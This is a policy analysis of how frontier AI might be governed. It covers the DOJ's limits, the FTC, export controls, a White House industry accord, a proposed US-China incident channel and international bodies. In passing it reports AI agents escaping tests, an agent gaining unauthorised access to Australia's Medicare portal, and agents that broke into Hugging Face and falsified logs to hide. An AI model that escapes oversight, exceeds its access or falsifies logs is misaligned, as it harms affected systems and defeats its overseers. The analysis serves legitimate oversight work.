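Clayton also argues that holding back is dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That may be a good argument against a pause, but it does not show that a later penalty would make American models safe. Whether enforcement after the fact is enough depends largely on whether irreversible harm is a real possibility. Townhall, a conservative outlet, attributes many warnings about rogue AI to science-fiction anxieties. Readers who agree can accept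 such enforcement without much worry, but anyone who gives irreversible harm even a small probability can't rely on the DOJ to prevent it.

### Too few experts and too few laws

The department employs lawyers and investigators, but testing a frontier model requires people with different skills. Its defenders can point out that prosecutors win medical-fraud cases by hiring expert witnesses. Those experts examine something that has already happened, with logs to read, a victim to interview and months to do the work. To decide whether a model is safe to release next week, the department would have to rely on another agency for both the staff and the conclusion.

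Prosecutors also need someone to have broken a law. Clayton's principle that a developer is responsible for what its product does is sensible, but it isn't federal criminal law, which punishes intentional intrusion. It looks more like product liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product without having meant any harm. Product liability is mostly state law, and injured people enforce it through their own lawyers, so the law that best supports Clayton's position is largely outside what the DOJ enforces.

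Private plaintiffs have started to use the courts. Civil-society groups led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that the companies keep building stronger models they know they can't control. TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the groups want the work stopped. Such a claim is hard to win. In a federal court, for instance, plaintiffs must show that they themselves face a concrete and imminent injury, and a risk to humanity in general may not count.

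Congress could instead pass a law written for AI agents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, outlined a bill in September that would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, it would also let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards. This would remove much of the difficulty of proving intent, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that somebody wanted the break-in. Hawley had not said when he would introduce the bill. If it passed, somebody would still have to define a reasonable safeguard, and without technical standards a jury would do so years after the engineers had to decide.

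### Who decides whom to prosecute?

The president appoints the attorney general and can dismiss him, so the department's priorities can change after any election, or between elections. In 2025, for example, Trump paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials. In a hostile commentary, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak points out that Attorney General Todd Blanche used to be the president's personal lawyer. Khan sees "extraordinary levels of backsliding" in enforcement against the wealthy and doubts that officials will seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president.

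A developer that counts on a friendly department today may still face an unfriendly one later, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, which is longer than a presidential term. A pardon would remove that risk, however, and Khan complains that this White House has already pardoned corporate lawbreakers. A later charge also would not make a model released in the meantime any safer.

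The opposite fear is that the government will do too much. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the executive branch can punish an AI company without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. Officials could then use safety as a pretext to punish a company for political speech, or for a model they find "too woke". The commentary is about the executive branch as a whole and does not name the DOJ. Prosecutors are less open to this criticism, because they must cite a statute, state the charge and prove it, and a convicted company can appeal.

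Courts mostly check prosecutors who go too far, though. If the department ignores a strong case because the company is politically favoured, a judge can rarely order it to prosecute. Investigations can also frighten people long before a judge sees any evidence.

That worry extends to people who criticise AI companies. On 16 September 2026 the DOJ issued a notice on foreign agents, people who must register with the department because they do political work in the United States for foreign interests. The notice didn't mention AI, but it came two days after Trump suggested that critics of AI were serving China, and critics of the administration read it in light of his remark. The timing is weak evidence of a plan to target campaigners for AI rules. Still, a group that takes foreign donations and lobbies for such rules now has a reason to seek legal advice, and the same department would decide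 whether to pursue it.

### Suing the states while policing the developers

The DOJ task force inherited the job of challenging state AI laws. Congress hasn't written national rules for frontier models, so a successful suit would usually remove a state's rule without a national one to replace it. The task force's defenders see no contradiction in its having this job. They argue that developers should have one set of national rules instead of fifty, and that government lawyers often bring some cases and contest others in the same field. This would be a strong answer if Congress had written the national rules.

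State laws are among the few that regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Illinois SB 315 adds audits, which can uncover a bad practice before anyone gets hurt. A state attorney general doesn't answer to the president, so some enforcement continues when federal officials lose interest. But a state may have few officials who understand the models, and California's law relies on fines and gives the state no power to block a release.

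### The federal alternatives

On technical grounds, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most obvious body within the US federal government to govern advanced AI. CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can find a dangerous ability before release, but it cannot stop the company from releasing the model anyway.

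Commerce also runs export controls, the fastest tool on the list. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without first publishing a draft rule, and the statute exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The Cato Institute finds "little to no justification" for controls the administration imposed on a leading AI company this year. It adds that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Export controls limit foreign access, so they are an odd way to stop a model that is dangerous at home, though losing foreign customers might persuade a company to wait.

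Anthropic also had trouble with the Pentagon. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief against the Pentagon's actions towards Anthropic. Both episodes suggest that the government can already put heavy pressure on a developer within days, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted on evidence of danger or out of irritation.

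The FTC needs less proof than a prosecutor. It can act against an "unfair" practice if the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It doesn't have to prove intent or wait for the injury to happen. The commission can ask a court for an order, and it has made companies delete models that they trained on improperly obtained data. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms over risks to consumers. But it usually can't impose a fine for a first offence. Congress designed it to be independent, but Trump dismissed two of its Democratic members in 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president.

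Congress could create an agency with the power to refuse approval. In 2023 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body that would license companies developing the most capable models. A licensing agency could both test models and act on the results. However, prior approval causes delays, and large developers might adapt to requirements that keep smaller competitors out. A middle course is to supervise developers without licensing each model, as the European Union's AI Office does.

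| Home | Speed | Expertise | Independence from the president | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ | Months or years per case | Hires or borrows it | Low | None if the release is lawful |
| CAISI | Can test before release | High | Low | None |
| Export controls | Days or weeks | Better on hardware than on models | Low, with little court review | Abroad only |
| FTC | Months or years; urgent court orders are quicker | Some | Weaker than Congress intended | Through a court or a settlement |
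| Licensing agency (proposed) | Years to set up; each model then waits | Would have to recruit it | Depends on the statute | Yes |
| State laws | States can legislate sooner than Congress | Low, unless auditors supply it | High | Usually none |

No existing body in the table has both the expertise to judge a model and clear authority to delay its release. The DOJ has neither. Its advantage is that it must prove its claims in public, which suits it to punishing a lie or a break-in but not to deciding whether a model is ready for release. If the US government wanted to use existing bodies, it could make CAISI's tests compulsory and have prosecutors deal with companies that cheat on them.

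### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The administration has tried to fill part of the gap with promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

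- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

These are sensible practices, and an external auditor could notice problems that a prosecutor would learn of only after a disaster. But each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super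 intelligence’ accord*.

Nobody can enforce the accord itself. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on it, but that gives them no power to fine a company that ignores the accord. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day.

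A company that signs the accord and then misleads people about it may still be liable under other laws. The FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception, and the DOJ's December guidance already draws on the accord. Investors may be the most demanding enforcers. Anthropic filed papers in October for a planned sale of shares to the public, and buyers can sue a company over an important falsehood in its prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A company that claimed in its prospectus to follow the accord would therefore need evidence that it does.

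Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has broken a promise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good or sees enough to form a view.

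Khan calls the voluntary commitments "laughably toothless", while the Cato Institute worries that officials can use hidden threats to make companies agree to such deals and then punish them at will. Both complaints can be true because no law determines who has broken the accord or what follows. A company the White House likes may get away with anything, while one it dislikes may face an export control.

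### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for proposing something firmer. Clayton leads it with Ferguson, Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its mission is to confront AI's threats to the public, infrastructure and national security without overregulating. Within 120 days it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play.

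The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the deadline would be 12 February. A new Congress will be in office by either date. According to Novak, Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so a recommendation to leave the law unchanged may meet more resistance than it would have in the autumn.

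At its first meeting the group discussed no new laws or rules, Stan reports, but commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The group has shown more interest in incident reports. After the visa episode it declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that late notice "will not be tolerated". Michael then got the task of designing a reporting system. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The group advises the president and has no statute to back its demand for disclosure. Clayton seemed to recognise this on 17 October, when he pointed to the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

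On 12 November Michael described progress towards national standards for developers' reports, according to CNA. The group also looked for ways to let banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. That fear is a serious obstacle, and it affects where the reports should go, because a company that has to tell a prosecutor about its own mistake will first ask its lawyers, who will tell it to write as little as possible.

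Aviation, Clayton's own example, has dealt with this since 1976 by letting American pilots report their errors in confidence to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots. The aviation regulator generally can't use these reports to penalise pilots, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI would send reports of near misses to a technical agency such as CAISI and let the DOJ pursue developers that hide an incident or lie about it.

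## What can an arrangement between the United States and China do?

If American developers had to tell a technical agency when AI agents escape, officials in Washington would find out sooner. Officials in Beijing still wouldn't know unless someone in Washington told them, even if the agents had entered Chinese computers. The two governments have been trying to set up a line for such warnings since September 2026. They have also promised, starting in 2024, to keep humans in charge of certain weapons decisions.

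### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither defined "control". An officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm from an AI-run warning system formally controls the decision, but the system may have largely determined it. The two leaders signed no treaty, so the understanding is a political promise. It required little new of Washington, because the United States had committed in its 2022 nuclear policy to keeping a human "in the loop". Still, it was apparently the first limit on AI that the leaders of both countries had publicly accepted together.

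The next step came under Trump, a few days before Xi's visit in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), although officials from both sides had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

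Late on 25 September the White House announced two results in a fact sheet that binds neither government. The fact sheet, quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), says the governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The announcement left out most of what an official would need to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not tell which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

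In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent confirmed the plan for a direct channel. He also said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not explain which tests he meant or how much each side would reveal about them. His statement describes what one side expected and commits neither government. It goes beyond September's agreement, which dealt with warnings after something had gone wrong. It also put the administration in the odd position of offering to discuss with China tests that it doesn't require of its own companies.

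Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted more coordination against AI's safety risks and AI that "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically. According to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, while Trump acknowledged that he and Xi had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. The claim came without a list of the guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, so he may have meant very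 little by "minimum guardrails".

The most specific result emerged a day later, in Bessent's interview with CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. One says humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require a person to take part whenever software picks a target, while under the second a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of later choices to machines. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the military understanding, and nobody has published a text that would bind either side. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding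 would work in practice. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

The promises about weapons would be easier to carry out than the incident channel, because each leader commands his own armed forces and can order them to keep a person in the decision. Neither government builds most of the AI systems that might cause an incident, so each would have to learn of an incident from a company before it could tell the other.

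### How a warning would reach the other capital

People who design communication channels between governments often start from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as a secure line, open at all hours, that carries notices about arms-control agreements in a short fixed format. The line has stayed in use even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, Russia used it to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

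An army knows when it is about to fire a missile, but a government may have no idea that a private company's agents have got loose. Suppose an American developer's agents break out of a test and enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu. A warning would need five steps:

1. The developer notices that its agents have left the test.
2. It reports the event to an agency at home.
3. The agency compares the event with a threshold that both governments have agreed.
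4. If the event is serious enough, an American official sends Beijing a notice with the time, the affected systems and a way to block the agents.
5. Someone in Beijing who understands the notice warns the hospital, answers, and asks for whatever is missing.

The developer may be slow to notice, particularly if the agents hide their activity. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do this by falsifying logs.

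Domestic incident reporting is the weakest part of the American side. Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal system of this kind. The White House launched a clearinghouse in July to coordinate work on software flaws found with AI's help, but The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that companies take part voluntarily and have no duty to report. California's SB 53 requires reports, but mostly of events that injure people or reveal a catastrophic risk, so it might not cover AI agents that read a hospital's files and left. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though it wrote those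 rules mainly for operators whose own networks are damaged.

Al-Sayed considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account. That may be slightly too strong, since companies sometimes report voluntarily, and a government can pass on what it happens to know. But a channel without reporting duties could make suspicion worse. If Chinese investigators found American agents in the hospital and had received no notice, they could not tell whether Washington was hiding the intrusion or did not know about it.

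The threshold for sending a notice is hard to set. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's trigger, the United States would send its notice as soon as it learned that the agents had entered the network in Chengdu. Under Chan's, it could wait until doctors lost access to their records, when the notice would be much less useful. But a low threshold would produce many notices, each an admission that a company had failed, and governments might soon look for reasons not to send them.

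One solution would be to let technicians exchange routine notices about intrusions and to involve politicians only when the harm is serious. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson says in VOA's report that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should be told quickly.

Beijing must also decide whether to believe the notice, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message and call it an accident. The technical details would help even if Beijing doubted the explanation, because it could still block a network address listed in the notice. Triolo expects that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes. Those staff would also have to answer when contacted. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his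 American counterpart.

The victim's government could also use a channel to ask questions. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that its staff fought the intrusion with an open Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models blocked them from using those models for defence. So the victim can know about an attack before the developer realises that its own agents are responsible. If a Chinese hospital were in that position, Beijing could ask Washington whether any American company was running such agents. Washington could give a reliable answer only if it could get one from the companies quickly.

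### Eighty-four days in Australia

A channel between governments could shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and the affected government learning of it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of the access in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

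The incident channel between the United States and China would not have helped, because Australia is not part of it. The table shows when Australian officials would have heard through an identical channel with the United States, if OpenAI had taken all the time the rules allowed and American officials had passed on its report the day they received it. The ranges reflect uncertainty about when in August the company found out.

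| Arrangement | Days from the access until Canberra knows |
|---|---|
| What happened | 84 |
| An incident channel and no reporting duty | 84 |
| A channel, and a duty to report within 15 days of discovery | 59 to 84 |
| A channel, and a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery | 45 to 75 |
| A channel, a 24-hour duty, and discovery within a day | 2 |

The channel alone makes no difference, because it speeds up only messages between governments, and nothing would have obliged OpenAI to inform Washington. American and Australian officials can already telephone each other, as close allies who share intelligence every day. A reporting duty would have saved up to 39 days. Most of the delay, between 44 and 74 days, came before OpenAI knew anything had happened, and only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened that part.

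The threshold might also have prevented the warning. Unauthorised access to a government portal meets Triolo's trigger, but it probably wouldn't meet Chan's unless the agent had also done serious damage. If it didn't, American officials could have known about the breach in August without having to tell anyone.

### Why start with two states?

Australia could treat the intrusion as a serious failure by an American company, but Chinese officials who found an American agent in a military network would have to consider whether the United States had attacked them. Al-Sayed warns that an attack on military or nuclear command systems, which are already entangled, might lead to nuclear escalation, and that American policy allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. An early message explaining an accident is therefore most useful between rivals, who are also the least likely to assume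 good faith. No other two countries both distrust each other this much and have so many frontier developers.

Another reason to begin with the United States and China is that their companies train nearly all of the most capable models, so the two governments could in principle cover most of the frontier without waiting for other countries. They can also move fast. The two leaders accepted Washington's proposal for a notification mechanism only days after it became public. But they moved that fast partly because they left the difficult questions open, and a threshold or a list of required details would take longer to negotiate.

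Secrets are easier to keep between two governments than among two hundred. This matters because a useful notice may describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But each government would be sending these notices to a rival with capable hackers. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

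Even cautious observers see some value in talking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He nevertheless told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries begin by discussing how each sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. That modest aim addresses the obstacle that Triolo and Al-Sayed identify, because most of the work needed to make a channel effective has to happen inside each country.

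Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is hopeful because the summit emphasized working-level contacts and crisis management. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said this emphasis suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which would give them a second channel to use if an AI accident looked like an attack.

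### Rivalry, secrecy and the people left out

McGuire is doubtful because the United States is ahead in the race but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which he argues complicates any cooperation. On 26 September, hours after the White House had announced the dialogue, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News.

Bessent also starts from the American lead but reaches a different conclusion. In May he said he did not think there would be discussions on AI if China were in front, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put American best practices and values in place and then "roll those out to the world". On that view, the leader talks because it can set the terms. The two men may not disagree much in practice, since a country can promote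 its own safety standards without showing anyone its technology.

How much secrecy hinders an arrangement depends on what the two sides share. A warning about an escaped agent can leave out the model's weights and training method, but it may reveal that an unreleased model exists and can break into a certain kind of system. Exchanging test methods is riskier, because a good test for a dangerous ability can show the other side how to bring that ability out. China also has its own reasons to keep quiet. A day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and a Chinese official who reported an accident would give him another example of a dangerous Chinese model.

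The dispute over chips is a more immediate threat. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks in retaliation for American weapons sales to Taiwan. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise. He is probably right about a line between technicians, which both sides would want in an emergency, but the broader dialogue on testing would be easy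 to cancel as a protest.

Leaders can also change their minds. Four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, yet by November the two were reportedly agreeing on guardrails. In Shenzhen he told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has only about two years left in office. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, does not expect summits to change the relationship in substance, and warns against "excessive illusions". A written agreement that named the responsible offices and the events they must report would be more likely to outlast both men, as the nuclear centres have outlasted the Soviet Union.

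A more durable agreement between Washington and Beijing would still exclude other countries. Other governments suspect that the leading powers will write rules to suit themselves. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the same meeting for a global alert system, Roytburg reports. The United States and China could agree to forward a notice whenever an accident affects a third country. That would have helped Australia if American officials had known about the Medicare portal, but Australia would have had no say in the threshold for sending a notice and no right to receive one.

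## What could an international body add?

A treaty open to all states could give a country like Australia a right to hear about AI incidents and a say in what counts as one. The European Union already makes developers report serious incidents to it. No other international body has that power, although several have started working on AI since 2024.

### What exists in December 2026

| Body | Members | What it can do | United States | China |
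|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assess existing research and report every year | Voted against it | Voted for it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Meet once a year and publish a summary | Calls it overreach | Supports it |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | Bind them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Outside |
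| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU | Compare test methods and run joint tests | Founding member | Outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation | Outside | Founder and host |

The UN bodies have the widest membership and almost no power. The General Assembly appointed the experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Two of the experts are American and two are Chinese. In their preliminary report in July, they warned that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel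 releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). They also counted more than 40 governance frameworks around the world and found that hardly anyone tests whether these work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

Before the vote was over, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). The panel has no authority over anyone, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what it might lead to. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that a "strictly scientific" panel can decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity without making political choices. That seems right for questions about how poor countries should develop, but less so for whether a given model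 deceives its testers.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July, and the next is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on a list of "priority areas" in time for a UN review in September 2027.

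Even that may be hard. In November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft about supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to vote in December. Several opponents objected to the procedure, which may help explain why Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had helped launch the appeal for a new international institution. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to steer a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. Still, most of these countries had supported the panel in February, and by November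 they could not agree on a text about supporting it.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these instruments that creates legal duties about AI systems themselves. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Parties to the convention must make sure that AI respects human rights and report on how they do so. But the convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so the convention might not have covered the test they escaped from. The United States has signed the convention but isn't bound by it because it hasn't ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations.

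The institutes in the network have the technical staff that diplomats lack. But they can't make a developer hand over a model, and most depend on developers' goodwill for access.

WAICO is the newest of the five. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its stated aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no inspections or penalties. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping at the same time presented China as a partner for developing countries and offered them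 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. Most members may well have joined for that kind of training.

### A regulator for 27 countries

The EU's AI Office already regulates AI across borders. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). No US federal body has clear authority to do that on safety grounds.

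The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The power to take a model off the market probably matters more to a large developer than the fine does.

The Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي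 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Office can question developers in both leading countries.

On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had filed incident reports, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report can't solve that problem. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said that investigations were possible.

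Access to the models has been another weak point. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May, before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not been able to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it, according to the same article. The Office can now order an evaluation, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments. But the Act mostly concerns models that companies offer in Europe. Virkkunen argues that it covers a model's whole life cycle, but a developer that used a powerful model only inside its laboratory in California could reasonably argue that the Act does not apply.

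EU members had already built most of what the Office needs. The EU has a parliament that can pass binding law, courts that hear companies' appeals, and a market that foreign developers don't want to lose. The Office also leaves much of the work to national authorities. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December, and the Office enforces it together with national regulators, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A global version of the Office would start without the parliament or the courts, so its founders would have to find some other way to make states comply.

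### Four older ways to get states to comply

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has no power over anybody. Scientists assess published research, and government delegates then review the summary line by line until they all accept it. This is slow, but it makes the science harder for those governments to dispute later in climate negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, calls the balance between scientific independence and political acceptance "fragile" and warns that institutions that lose it wither.

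Like the IPCC, the UN's AI panel relies on existing research. Governments don't negotiate its text as they do the IPCC's, so it can report every year, but they are also freer to ignore it. Its larger handicap is access to evidence, because the logs of an escaped AI agent are on a company's servers, while anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere.

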